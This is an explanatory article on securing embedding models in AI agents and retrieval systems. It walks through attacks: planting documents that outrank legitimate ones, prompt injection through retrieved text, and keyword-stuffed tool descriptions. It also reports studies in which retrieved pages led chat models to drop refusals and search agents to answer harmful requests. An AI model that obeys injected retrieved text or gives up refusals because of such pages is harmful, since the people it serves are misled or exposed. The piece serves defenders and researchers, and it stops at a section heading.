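# Securing and overseeing embedding models in AI agents and retrieval systems

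## What embedding models decide inside an agent

An embedding model, or encoder, is a neural network that turns a text or an image into a fixed-length list of numbers, called its vector or embedding. Texts on related subjects get vectors that point in similar directions, so a program can match a question about parcels that never came to a passage about late deliveries, even if the two share no words. A common use is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents for a language model to read before it answers.

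Agents use embedding search for more than documents. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, often over many steps, such as searching a mailbox and then updating a calendar. No agent can take in every stored file, past conversation and available tool at each step, so some component must select a few. In many systems, that component compares vectors and passes on the items whose vectors are closest to the query's. The encoder, the vector database and the rules for comparing vectors form the embedding layer.

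The embedding model matters for security because anyone who can write text that it ranks highly can change what the agent reads without touching the language model. Researchers have closely examined one such attack, in which an attacker plants a document in a searched collection so that the system will retrieve it. They have given much less attention to the safety of the embedding model itself. Judging either problem begins with knowing how a similarity score is computed and which of an agent's decisions depend on it.

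### How an encoder learns what counts as similar

Encoders learn from pairs. Developers collect queries together with texts that answer them, and adjust the network so that the vectors of a matching pair move together while those of other texts move away. The usual objective for this contrastive learning, InfoNCE, resembles a multiple-choice exam. For a query q with a matching text d⁺ and a set of wrong answers,

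loss = −log [ exp(s(q, d⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(s(q, d)/τ) ]

Here s is the similarity score, the sum runs over the match and every wrong answer, and τ is a small constant (the temperature) that magnifies differences between scores. The loss approaches zero when the match scores well above everything else. For example, if τ is 0.1, the match scores 0.96 and the only wrong answer scores 0.60, the loss is about 0.03 and there is almost nothing to correct. If the wrong answer scores 0.90 instead, the loss is about 0.44.

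Embedding models learn the most from near misses, which developers deliberately collect and call hard negatives. GitHub credits hard negatives with the biggest quality gains in the embedding model behind Copilot's code search. In one training example, the query is how a program populates its table of stop words. The match is the function that loads the table from a file. The hard negatives are functions that load words into a table or read stop words from a file but don't answer the question. GitHub collected such cases from public repositories and from internal GitHub and Microsoft repositories, and used language models to find the hardest ones. The average score on its benchmarks rose from 0.362 with the old model to 0.498 with the new one.

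The training pairs determine which texts an encoder places close together. An encoder trained on a million coding questions places a function near the question it answers. Nothing in the loss refers to honesty or harm, so an encoder learns those distinctions only to the extent that its training pairs happen to reflect them.

### From scores to a ranking

When a request arrives, the system encodes it and compares its vector with the stored ones. The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

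cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a score of 0 means they are at right angles. For vectors of length one, the denominator is 1, so the score is the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates. The retriever is the component that ranks the candidates and passes on the best k.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to follow a ranking by hand. Suppose the query is (0.6, 0.8), document A is (0.8, 0.6) and document B is (1, 0), all of length one. Document A scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and document B scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60. With k set to 1, the retriever passes only A to the language model.

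Now somebody adds a document whose vector is (0.65, 0.76). It scores 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.76, or about 0.998, and ranks first. With k at 1, the retriever no longer returns document A. One person with permission to add a file has changed what the model reads without editing A, altering the encoder or breaking into the database.

The similarity score depends only on the direction of the vectors. It does not measure whether a document is true, whether its author has authority on the subject, or whether the person asking has permission to read it. A company's current travel policy, last year's version and a stranger's email that claims to explain the hotel limit will all lie close to the question "what is the hotel limit?", and the email may well lie closest, since its author could phrase it to match. A search over every file in the company will rank the salary spreadsheet first for anyone who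 asks about salaries, unless a separate access check removes it before the results reach the reader. The system has to get dates, authorship and access rights from records kept alongside the vectors.

A ranking also puts some item first even when nothing fits. *Tool search with embeddings* (Keetay, 2025), a recipe for developers who build on Anthropic's Claude models, encodes eight tools and searches them for "stock market data". The stock price tool scores 0.524 and the market news tool 0.469. The search was set to return three results, so it also returned the next nearest tool, a compound interest calculator that scored 0.244. A minimum score would have excluded the calculator, but thresholds need tuning for each encoder. In the same recipe, the obviously correct tool for checking the weather scores only 0.560, well below the 0.96 in the two-coordinate example.

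The harm a wrongly ranked text can do depends on who reads it. A person using a search engine skips a bad result, but a language model receives retrieved text in the same input as its owner's instructions and cannot reliably tell the two apart. Prompt injection is text in that input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It can arrive without an encoder, for example in a web page that the agent opens. The embedding layer adds another route, because a text that ranks highly for a common request reaches the model whenever somebody makes that request. A planted document can be retrieved without a successful injection, since the model may ignore the instructions in it. A planted document with no instructions can still mislead by stating something false.

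### Chunks, keywords and reranking

Few systems rank whole documents by vector alone. Encoders cut off input beyond a limited length, so developers first split documents into chunks. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embeddings vs. Grep*, measured how much chunking affects code search. They scored rankings by nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the relevant files appear near the top of the first ten results. On code from the web framework Django, an encoder scored 0.153 below keyword search when it read whole files, and 0.119 above keyword search when the files were split into chunks of 1,000 characters.

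In this set-up, each file takes the score of its highest-scoring chunk. This is a sensible rule for finding code, but one well-placed paragraph can lift a long, otherwise ordinary file to the top of the results.

The keyword search in that comparison was BM25, a formula from before the era of neural encoders that many search engines still use. For each word t of the query it adds

IDF(t) × f (k₁ + 1) / ( f + k₁ (1 − b + b × length / average length) )

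where f counts how often the word occurs in the document, IDF (inverse document frequency) is large for words that are rare in the collection, and k₁ and b are constants. Repeating a word helps less each time, and long documents get a discount. Grep, the standard command-line search, is simpler still: it finds the lines that match a given string or pattern.

BM25 and the encoder fail on different queries. Xue and colleagues give an example in which one change to the data library pandas was described in two ways. The developer's title contained the words DOC and docs, so BM25 favoured documentation files and ranked the correct file eighth, while the encoder ranked it first. When the description was rewritten in the code's own terms, BM25 ranked the file first and the encoder ranked it seventh. BM25 won outright on more than a fifth of the queries in the two main query sets. None of the classifiers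 or language-model judges the researchers tried could predict which queries those would be.

Hybrid search runs both embedding search and keyword search, then merges the two ranked lists. A common merging method, reciprocal rank fusion, ignores the search scores and adds up 1/(c + rank) for each item across the lists, with the constant c often set to 60. An item ranked fifth in both lists gets 1/65 + 1/65, or about 0.031, while an item ranked first in one and fortieth in the other gets 1/61 + 1/100, or about 0.026. Fusion thus favours items that do reasonably well on both meaning and wording.

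A reranker can then reorder the shortlist. It is a slower model that reads the query and each candidate together, whereas an encoder compresses each into a vector separately. On Xue and colleagues' 604 development queries, plain fusion scored highest at 0.609, followed by a reranker over both lists (0.574), the encoder (0.550) and BM25 (0.507). On 539 held-out test queries, fusion still beat the encoder, but by less (0.551 to 0.533).

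For a defender, the order of the stages matters more than these margins. A reranker scores only the documents the retriever passed on, so it cannot restore a good document that a planted one pushed off the shortlist. It also scores relevance, as the encoder does, so adding one may change which texts an attacker can get through, but it does not make the pipeline check for truth or permission.

### How far agents depend on embeddings

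People who argue for securing the embedding layer often assume that agents increasingly rely on it. The evidence for this is mixed and varies by the kind of decision.

Tools are the clearest counter-example. Agents with many tools need a way to find the right one, because tool descriptions take up room in the model's input and long lists cause mistakes. Anthropic's current developer guide, *Tool search tool*, says that a typical set-up with five connected services uses about 55,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) before any work begins, and that Claude gets worse at choosing tools when it has more than 30 to 50. Developers can instead load only a search function at the start. Claude then searches for the tools it needs, and the system returns up to five matches by default.

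Both built-in versions of tool search work on words. In one, Claude writes a regular expression, a pattern the text must match. In the other, it writes a query, and BM25 scores it against the names and descriptions of the tools and their arguments. Developers who want to use embeddings have to build the search themselves, and Keetay's recipe supplies the code. The word-based versions are useful in their own right. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, reports that tool search raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 on tests with large tool libraries from 49% to 74%, and that of Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%.

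OpenAI's *Tool search* describes a different approach. The model starts with the names and short descriptions of groups of tools and requests a group by name, and the system then loads the full definitions. Developers can also run the search in their own application by any method they like. The guide does not mention embeddings, but it warns developers whose applications add tools mid-conversation to expose only trusted definitions, which is sound advice for any search method.

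Spring AI, a framework for Java developers, lets them choose how an agent searches for tools. Its *Tool Search Tool* can search by vectors, keywords, regular expressions (the default) or a "decision model". According to Spring, keyword and vector search return their closest matches even when no tool can do the job, although its keyword search drops hits below a minimum score. The decision model assesses both which tool fits best and whether any fits at all, so it can return nothing, as it does when asked for the capital of Peru. But it has to read every tool description on every search, so for catalogues of hundreds of tools Spring suggests first making a shortlist with an index that needs less computation, such as a vector index. With a vector index, the decision model again sees only the tools that similarity search has selected.

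Embedding search is a feasible way to find tools for an agent. In *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models*, Mudunuri, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested a prototype with 121 tools on 140 queries. At least one relevant tool came first for 85.0% of the queries and appeared in the top three for 97.1%. Tools that do similar things were harder to tell apart. A relevant tool came first 84.0% of the time for file operations, such as reading, writing and copying, compared with 92.0% for database tools. The reported 99.6% reduction in tokens is less convincing, because the figure is the same whether the system loads one tool or ten, and ten tools out of 121 would normally take up about a twelfth of the original space. The test also didn't measure how many deployed agents use embedding search.

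Coding agents, probably the most widely used kind, vary more in whether they use embedding models. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) describes keyword search as the predominant design among commercial assistants. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* (2026) explains why the company's coding agent reads files and runs grep instead of keeping an index of vectors. Thousands of engineers may change the code faster than an indexing pipeline can update, so a search can return a function that somebody renamed two weeks ago. The drawback of Claude Code's approach is that Claude needs enough information at the start to search in roughly the right place, since a vague search over an enormous codebase fills its context window before the work begins.

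Other companies have instead added semantic search to their agents. GitHub's coding agent, which had relied on exact matching, can now search by meaning as well (*Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search*, 2026). Tasks took only 2% less time, at the same quality. GitLab has extended its embedding-based code search to its agentic chat (partiaga, *Semantic Code Search*, 2026). Snowflake's *Semantic code search* describes an agent whose search tool has semantic, keyword and hybrid modes.

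Cursor, an AI code editor, is hard to put in a single category. In November 2025 Cursor reported that semantic search made its agent 12.5% more accurate. In a separate test on users, summarised by AI Engineer (2026), 2.6% more of the agent's code survived in projects of at least 1,000 files. Yet when a customer noticed that the agent was running only greps and file reads on a fully indexed project, Cursor replied in the forum thread *Semantic search isn't being used / isn't in agent toolset?* that this was expected and that its newer models are tuned for that kind of search.

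Two experiments help explain why keyword search works so well for agents. In the first, Xue and colleagues had a language model add likely function names and error terms to each query before BM25 ran. On their curated queries, this raised BM25's score from 0.498 to 0.613, above the encoder's 0.532. An agent that invents its own search terms does much the same. In the second experiment, they gave a coding agent 96 tasks and varied only its search tool. The share of tasks in which it edited exactly the right files varied by about 0.04 between tools. On 30 of the tasks, that share ranged from 0.03 to 0.30 across four set-ups with different language models.

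*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared grep with vector search over long conversation histories, using 116 questions. When results went straight into the model's input, grep gave more correct answers for every pairing of model and agent software. The smallest gap was 76.7% to 75.0%, and the largest was 86.2% to 62.9%. When the system wrote the results to a file for the agent to open, vector search did better in five of ten pairings. The case for grep is weaker than these results suggest, because every run in the researchers' own agent software, including those counted as grep-only, began with the 15 nearest results from a vector search.

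The available surveys measure the use of agents or search products, but not how often agents make decisions by similarity. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 37% of respondents used agents at work daily in April 2026, up from 14% in the company's 2025 survey. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which draws on data from more than a thousand customers, found that adoption of agent frameworks had nearly doubled in a year, to almost 18% of organisations. Neither report shows what those agents search with, and Datadog's has no figure for embeddings or vector search.

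Surveys about search have the opposite gap. *The State of Search & AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 330 IT leaders that a research firm conducted for the search vendor Elastic, found that 82% of organisations used keyword search, 52% hybrid, 39% semantic and 24% vector search. Only 12% had adopted RAG, and another 42% planned to within six months. These figures cover search across whole organisations, most of it presumably done by people. *It's official* (Wallace and Vasan, 2025), written for the database company Redis, reports that 43% of developers who build agents use Redis for memory and storage, but Redis also stores plain records, so the figure is weak evidence of vector use. VentureBeat's *The AI context gap* comes closest to a direct measure. It surveyed 101 organisations about the retrieval systems that feed their agents, and OpenAI's file search (40%) and Google's Vertex AI Search (38%)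 ranked ahead of every dedicated vector database. The sample is small, and the survey includes no earlier figure for comparison.

The premise is therefore unproven as a general claim. Embeddings remain a common way to search documents, and their use has grown in several coding agents, but the best-documented tool searches don't use them by default. No survey cited here measures the share of agent decisions that depend on similarity, so an organisation that wants to know its own exposure has to count those decisions in its own systems.

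### Listing the decisions in one system

Counting means listing each point in the agent where a similarity score determines what happens next. Five kinds of decision cover most systems: the choice of documents, tools, memories, cached answers and models. The first two have already been discussed. Memories are notes that an agent keeps from earlier sessions. Many systems recall the notes closest to the current request, but others, such as Anthropic's memory tool, use ordinary file operations and no vectors. A semantic cache stores earlier questions with their answers, and when a new question is similar enough to a stored one to pass a threshold, the system returns the stored answer without running the model. A similarity router compares a request with sample requests for each available model and forwards it to the model with the nearest samples. Datadog found that more than 70% of organisations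 use three or more models, so some form of routing must be common, though nobody seems to have counted the routers that use similarity.

For each decision, a reviewer then needs to know who can write candidates (the texts that compete for a place in the ranking), who can query, what action follows from the result, and what else checks the result before the action takes effect. The list of who can write should include people who can do so indirectly. If an agent saves notes about the mail it reads, everyone who sends it mail has some control over what goes into its memory.

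The table applies the list to a hypothetical but typical agent that handles email for a company's staff. The agent drafts replies from past mail and shared files, remembers preferences, uses calendar and customer-record tools, caches answers to routine questions and sends simple messages to a cheaper model.

| Decision | Who can write candidates | Who can query | What action follows | What else checks the result |
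|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: which mails and files to read for a reply | Anyone who knows the address; staff, for shared files | The employee, and any sender whose message triggers a draft | The agent quotes the text or acts on it | Access rights on files; the employee's review, if drafts wait for it |
| Memories: which saved notes to recall | The agent, from chats and from mail that outsiders wrote | The agent, in any later session | An old note shapes a new reply, such as where to send invoices | Often nothing, unless the employee can inspect and delete notes |
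| Tools: which functions to load | The developer, and the operators of connected services | The agent, in words it may take from an incoming mail | The agent calls the tool and may send data out | A list of approved tools; confirmation before sending or deleting |
| Cached answers: whether an old answer will do | Anyone whose earlier question produced a stored answer | Everyone who shares the cache | The old answer goes out and no model runs | Expiry dates; a separate cache for each user |
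| Routing: which model handles the message | The developer, who writes the sample requests | Anyone whose text reaches the router, senders included | A cheaper and perhaps less robust model handles it | A fixed rule that sends risky tasks to the stronger model |

The documents row deserves attention first because outsiders can both write candidates and submit queries. An outsider can send one message that the system stores and later send another that asks a matching question, thereby supplying both vectors in the comparison. Searching the company handbook with the same encoder is far less risky because only a few employees can edit the handbook.

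The last two columns show where to focus. If the agent recalls the wrong newsletter while drafting a reply that a person will read, the harm is small. But if it recalls a false note about a supplier's bank details and the payment goes out automatically, a confirmation step would have helped far more than a better encoder. Rows should come first if outsiders can write to the source, the action is hard to reverse and the final column is empty, however good the search is.

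Some rows will turn out not to involve vectors. An email agent built on Anthropic's default tool search, for example, finds its tools by matching words. That row should stay on the list, with a note that it doesn't use vectors, because a candidate's text affects its keyword ranking too. Anthropic advises developers to add common keywords to tool descriptions so that searches find them, and a hostile author can do the same.

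Logs of actual searches are the best source for filling in the table. Asking the agent is not enough, because models often list the wrong tools when a user asks what they have, as the company warned in the Cursor thread. Settings can also mislead. That customer's panel showed a complete index, while the logs showed only greps. Conversely, in the supposedly grep-only runs of Sen and colleagues, a vector search had already filled part of the input. Cursor itself defines its agent's tools and changes them over time, so the owner of a system that includes such a product needs to check the list again after each update.

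## Checking whether an encoder has had safety training

A list of the decisions that depend on vectors does not show how the encoder that produces them treats harmful requests. Developers usually address this in training for the chat model that reads the results. *DANGERLENS* (2026), a study of the dangerous knowledge that remains in models after safety training, explains that developers use demonstrations and preference ratings to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, redirect them or otherwise avoid helping.

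An encoder cannot refuse a request because it turns every input into a vector and outputs nothing else. Even if it mapped harmful requests to a special reserved vector, the retriever would still return that vector's nearest neighbours. A refusal has to come from another component, such as a text filter that blocks harmful-looking queries before they reach the encoder.

Safety training for an encoder has to change where its vectors fall, so that a harmful request lands far from the passages that would satisfy it. Ordinary contrastive training moves the request closer to such passages if its pairs include, say, a question about forging a signature and a text that answers it.

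### Six encoders and 520 harmful requests

*Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval* (BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy, 2025) provides the most direct test of whether an encoder has had safety training. The researchers took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set that covers cybercrime, weapons and drugs, misinformation, harassment and other illegal activity. A language model without strong safeguards wrote an article in answer to each request. The researchers split the articles into 1,796 passages of at most 100 tokens, mixed them with passages from English Wikipedia and had six encoders search the mixture. To measure ordinary retrieval ability, they also tested the encoders on factual questions from two public sets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

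| Encoder | Passage written for the request ranks first | Such a passage is in the top five | Any harmful passage ranks first | Natural Questions: passage with the answer ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 15.96% | 34.42% | 43.08% | 44.52% |
| Contriever | 50.19% | 71.92% | 90.77% | 40.58% |
| LLM2Vec | 61.35% | 81.92% | 99.04% | 50.91% |
| NV-Embed | 59.04% | 78.46% | 97.50% | 59.61% |
| Promptriever | 49.23% | 78.08% | 99.42% | 50.22% |
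| BGE-en-icl | 52.69% | 78.46% | 93.85% | 62.66% |

Four of the six ranked a passage written for the request first more than half the time. The top-five column matters more for most RAG systems because they pass several results to the language model. On requests about chemical and biological weapons or drugs, for example, BGE-en-icl ranked the right passage first 25.00% of the time but had it in the top five 78.12% of the time.

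BehnamGhader and colleagues describe performance on harmful and ordinary queries as strongly correlated, but give no coefficient. The published first-place scores yield a correlation of about 0.48 with Natural Questions and 0.66 with TriviaQA, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Without DPR, both fall below 0.4. DPR doesn't fit the claim well, because it beat Contriever on Natural Questions but found far fewer harmful passages. DPR was trained on factual questions, so its low score may reflect a lack of training on instructions such as "write a tutorial" and is not evidence of safety training.

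The safety training of the underlying language model didn't carry over either. LLM2Vec and Promptriever both start from a version of Llama 3.1 that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, while NV-Embed and BGE-en-icl start from models without such training. The first-place scores average 55.3% for the Llama pair and 55.9% for the other two. The four encoders differ in other ways too, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it shows no benefit from starting with a safety-trained model. Refusal is a property of a model's answers, and contrastive training reorganizes the model's internal representations according to which texts match.

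Some encoders, such as Promptriever, also accept instructions about what a relevant document should contain. The researchers generated ten different passages for each of 50 harmful requests, and a detailed description of each one. Given a description, Promptriever placed the intended passage at an average rank of 2.09, on a scale where 0 is the closest match and 100 the furthest. A malicious user could use such an encoder to choose the most useful of several dangerous documents.

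In the last experiment, NV-Embed retrieved passages for three chat models. Adding passages made the answers of all three more harmful, and with ten passages a safety classifier flagged 67.12% of Llama3-8B-Instruct's answers. That figure overstates the effect of retrieval alone, because the prompt also included instructions never to refuse and to treat the request as fictional. A deployed assistant would normally have instructions to refuse harmful requests.

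The test has other weaknesses. Encoders may favour machine-written text, and each harmful passage was a direct answer to the request it was meant to match. Wikipedia has few step-by-step guides to crime, so few of its passages could match the requests as closely. The three chat models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently to the same passages.

### Tests on newer models

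BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, came closest to a replication in *LLM2Vec-Gen*. They ran the harmful requests through encoders built on Alibaba's Qwen3 language models. The share of requests with the right harmful passage in the top five rose with model size, from 31.5% at 0.6 billion parameters to 46.7%, 50.8% and 54.2% at 1.7, 4 and 8 billion. Ordinary retrieval scores for the three larger encoders also rose, from 34.9 to 41.1 and 42.7. Because these encoders share a model family and a training method, they are better evidence than the 2025 comparison that harmful and ordinary retrieval improve together.

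The Qwen3 scores are lower than the 78% to 82% that the four encoders built on language models reached in 2025. But these Qwen3 encoders were trained without labelled pairs of queries and answers, which makes them weaker at retrieval generally, so their lower scores don't show that encoders have become safer.

Researchers have also begun to replace machine-written passages with real ones. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) contains 987 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia pages. It gives the language model fixed documents, so it tests the model's response and not the encoder's ranking. Because ordinary Wikipedia pages can answer harmful questions, removing obviously dangerous files from a collection won't remove every page that could answer one.

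### Telling harmful text from harmless text

An encoder that does nothing to keep harmful passages out of the results might still represent the difference between a harmful request and a harmless one. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024) tested 11 encoders for this in *Safe-Embed*. They were interested in filters that store the vectors of known harmful prompts and block any new prompt whose vector is too close to one of them.

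They compared 250 harmless prompts with harmful ones that used similar words. Raw cosines would have misled them, because some encoders give high scores to almost any two texts. They therefore subtracted each encoder's average score for random pairs of prompts:

normalised score = (cosine − average cosine) / (1 − average cosine)

For the encoder ST5-Base, random pairs averaged 0.721, so the correction turns a raw score of 0.90 into 0.64. For SBERT-all, random pairs averaged 0.092, and the same raw score becomes 0.89. The correction helps when comparing two encoders or moving a threshold from one to another.

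Encoders separated harmless from harmful figures of speech fairly well, with an average normalised similarity score of 0.359 between the two versions. They did worse when only the context changed (0.592). For example, a question about stealing a car in the video game *GTA 4* lay close to the same question with no mention of the game. Historical subjects were hardest (0.637). Asking why Hitler attacked Poland and asking why he was right to do so produced similar vectors, so a filter strict enough to block requests for propaganda would also block history students.

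General benchmark scores were a poor guide to how well an encoder distinguished types of harm. In a second test, Kim and colleagues took each of 939 harmful prompts and counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours belonged to the same type of harm. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and a version of LLM2Vec, both strong on those benchmarks, scored below the much smaller ST5-Base. These results cover short English prompts and encoders from 2024 or earlier, so they are mainly of historical interest.

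Separating harmful from harmless text would not by itself make search safe. Suppose an encoder placed every request for malware in one region and every innocent programming question in another. If it also placed malware tutorials near the requests for malware, a search would find those tutorials more accurately than with a cruder encoder. The separation would help a filter that blocks the whole region, but without one, the search rankings would be more useful to an attacker.

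### When an agent reads relevant pages

Retrieval can weaken a language model's safety behaviour even if nobody has planted anything in the collection. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages. Some pages helped with the request, some were neutral and some argued against it. Another model scored each answer from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

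Across eight open models, the average score rose from 1.80 without a page to 2.66 when the model fetched a relevant one through a tool. The share of answers scoring at least 3 rose from 28.7% to 47.1%. Pages that opposed the harmful act still raised the average to 2.25. One model that had refused to write a bomb threat complied after reading a fire warden's page about evacuating a building. The harmful details in such answers were often missing from the page, so the researchers suggest that a page on the subject brings out harmful knowledge the model already has.

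The effect disappeared when the pages were irrelevant, with an average of 1.72. The researchers chose the pages in advance, so they did not test an encoder, but the effect depended on relevance to the request, which is what an encoder learns to find. A better encoder could therefore give an agent more of the material that weakens its refusals, even from a collection of safety leaflets.

The effect was much smaller on some closed models. Pages opposing the harmful act raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by 0.07 to 0.09 points, but raised those of two Gemini models by 0.39 and 0.61. Companies have since released newer models, so these sizes are a poor guide to current agents. The direction of the effect agrees with *SafeSearch* (2025), which found that search agents gave harmful answers up to twice as often as the language models they were built on. Its remedy was to train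 the agent with rewards for safety and usefulness.

The timing of the fetch also mattered. The average fell from 2.66 to 2.44 when Nawal and colleagues had the model fetch the page in response to a harmless first message and only then sent the harmful request. Part of the problem is therefore how the agent handles a request, which no encoder could correct.

Filtering the pages did not help much either. A safety classifier that read only the pages flagged 39.4% of those that directly enabled the harmful act. When it read each page together with the request, it flagged 86.1% of these pairs and none of 488 harmless pairs. When the researchers replaced the harmful request with a neutral instruction to summarise the same pages, it flagged only 35.0%. The classifier was relying largely on the wording of the request, which an attacker can disguise.

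### Attempts to train the encoder itself

A single encoder often serves several applications, so one change to it could protect them all. The longest line of work concerns CLIP, a pair of encoders from OpenAI that place images and captions in the same vector space. In *Safe-CLIP*, Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) retrained CLIP to treat an unsafe input as though the unsafe part had been removed.

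They built 165,000 training examples. Each has a harmless photograph and caption, an unsafe rewriting of the caption and a generated unsafe image. One part of the training loss moves the vector of each unsafe item towards its safe partner:

loss = −(1/N) Σ [ cos(T(t\*), T₀(t)) + cos(V(v\*), V₀(v)) ]

T and V are the text and image encoders being trained, and T₀ and V₀ are frozen copies of the originals. The safe caption and image are t and v, and an asterisk marks their unsafe versions. The loss is lowest when the new encoder places an unsafe caption where the old one placed its safe version. A second term keeps safe items at their old positions, so that programs built on CLIP still work. Two contrastive terms serve the same two purposes between captions and images.

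The safety training reduced the share of searches whose top result was an explicit image when unsafe captions were used to search a mixture of safe and unsafe images. That share fell from 57.1% to 8.4% on the NudeNet collection and from 47.8% to 16.7% on a collection with more varied harms. However, the model lost some general ability. In *SafeR-CLIP*, Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) attribute this loss to forcing each unsafe concept towards one fixed partner. They instead redirected each concept to the closest safe alternative, and recovered up to 8.0% in accuracy at classifying images into categories that the model had not trained on.

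The most recent successor, *ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026), labels the caption and the image separately and moves only the unsafe one. The researchers observed that an unsafe caption can produce a harmless image. For example, a caption about fraud may yield a picture of an ordinary office. In their generated data, 39% of the pairs combined one safe item with one unsafe item. Earlier methods treated both as unsafe and so displaced harmless content. The table shows how often each model returned a harmful item first in the researchers' tests. HySAC is a related model that keeps harmful content findable.

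| Model | Caption to image, ViSUv2 | Caption to image, NudeNet | Image to caption, ViSUv2 | Image to caption, NudeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.2% | 57.1% | 95.4% | 65.6% |
| Safe-CLIP | 62.9% | 8.2% | 71.2% | 28.8% |
| HySAC | 32.1% | 3.8% | 79.4% | 15.6% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 21.0% | 0.0% | 23.1% | 70.3% |
| ShieldCLIP | 3.5% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 0.0% |

A test has to cover both directions, as SafeR-CLIP's results show. It returned no explicit NudeNet images for unsafe captions, but it did slightly worse than the original CLIP when the image was the query. ShieldCLIP's 3.5% also calls for some caution because its developers built ViSUv2 and trained the model on it. When they trained it on the older Safe-CLIP data instead, the figure was 34.5%. How well this kind of safety training works depends heavily on how closely the training examples match the harmful content users later search for.

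In their 2026 study of Qwen3 models, BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues trained a text encoder to represent the answer its language model would give, without writing the answer out. For a harmful request, that answer is normally a refusal, so the vector should represent the refusal. In the 8-billion-parameter model, this training reduced the share of requests with the right harmful passage in the top five results from 54.2% to 45.0%. The largest relative reduction was 22.6%, in the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

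These are real improvements, but an encoder that still finds the right harmful passage for 45% of requests is a weak safeguard. The refusal vectors remain specific to the request, which may explain the modest effect. When the researchers decoded the vector of a request about fraud, they found words such as "illegal", but also "fraud" and "fraudulent". Similarity search will therefore still treat a refusal to discuss fraud as a text about fraud.

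A developer using the method would also give up some general embedding quality for a partial reduction in harmful retrieval. The 8-billion-parameter encoder scored 61.9 on MTEB, a general benchmark for embedding models, while an LLM2Vec encoder of the same size trained on labelled pairs scored 65.7.

### Why some users need harmful text to stay findable

Content moderators have to find the material that safety training would hide. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (2025), which a TikTok engineer presented, describes a production system that uses embedding search alongside ordinary classifiers to respond quickly to new harmful trends. This search works only if harmful posts lie near each other. An encoder that placed them beside their harmless counterparts would make work harder for moderators, fraud investigators and people who study extremism.

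Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models*, make a similar objection to erasing unsafe concepts, because it weakens a model's ability to tell safe content from unsafe. Their alternative, HySAC, uses a curved space in which safe content lies near the centre and unsafe content further out. An application can move a query towards the centre to get safe results, or leave it in place for a user with a reason to see unsafe content. The application may have information about the user on which to base that choice, but the protection works only if the application applies it.

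The text of a search often doesn't show its purpose. A bank's fraud team and a fraudster may type the same question about fake invoices, and the encoder will give both the same vector. Only the surrounding system can distinguish the two searches, because it has information about the user's account and task.

Safety training is also easy to bypass when the dangerous document is still in the collection. A hybrid search would still find it through BM25 if the query contained the right words, and anyone with a copy of the files could search them with another encoder. For an agent, even successful redirection might not be enough, because Nawal and colleagues found that relevant warnings made some models more compliant.

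The case for safety training is therefore strongest for public image search and image generation, where few users need explicit results and the reductions are large. For text search inside an agent, the published gains are too small to rely on, so controls on the collection, on access and on the agent's actions should come first. An organisation that both serves the public and moderates content could use a safety-trained encoder for the public and an unmodified one that only its moderators can access.

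### Reading a model card and running a test

A reviewer should check the model card, where a developer describes a model's training, test results and limits, for results on the encoder itself. The base language model's safety training reveals little about the encoder's safety, as LLM2Vec and Promptriever showed. A developer's assurance that it cleaned the training data also reveals little. The Safe-CLIP experiments included a CLIP model trained on a web collection from which its makers had removed explicit content. This model returned explicit NudeNet images first in 55.6% of searches, almost as often as the original CLIP (57.1%), and on the more varied collection it did worse than the original (64.0% against 47.8%).

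| Subject | What a useful card would report | What to do if the card is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | The test set, the number of results counted, and scores for this encoder and a comparable one | Ask the developer, then run a local test |
| Ordinary quality after safety training | Retrieval scores before and after, including harmless queries on sensitive subjects | Compare with the unmodified encoder on real queries |
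| Robustness to planted documents | Recall at k, and what the attacker knew about the encoder | Test on a copy of the system's own collection |
| Inversion (recovering text from its vector) | How much text testers recovered, and what access they had | Protect the vectors as carefully as the text |

A developer may have done safety work even if the model card doesn't mention any. It may keep its results private, or put a text filter around the encoder that a card for the bare model wouldn't mention. A buyer can ask for the results in writing, but should treat the encoder's safety training as unknown until they arrive.

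A local test can be small, but it needs harmful requests that suit the application, a matching passage for each, ordinary queries with known answers, and harmless queries that look dangerous, like the one about the video game. The passages need only discuss the right subject, so they can leave out working instructions. Testers should keep them in an isolated copy of the collection and count results at the same k as the live system. They should run the harmful requests through the encoder alone, then through the whole pipeline with and without retrieval, because only the pipeline runs show whether the language model acts on the retrieved passages.

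The scores are meaningful only when compared. If an encoder finds few harmful passages but also misses ordinary answers, it is probably weak. If it misses harmful passages and also does poorly on harmless queries about the same subjects, it may have had safety training that goes too far. Only an encoder that finds few harmful passages and does well on everything else shows the pattern successful safety training should produce. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of harm tested.

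## Checking where encoders and stored vectors come from

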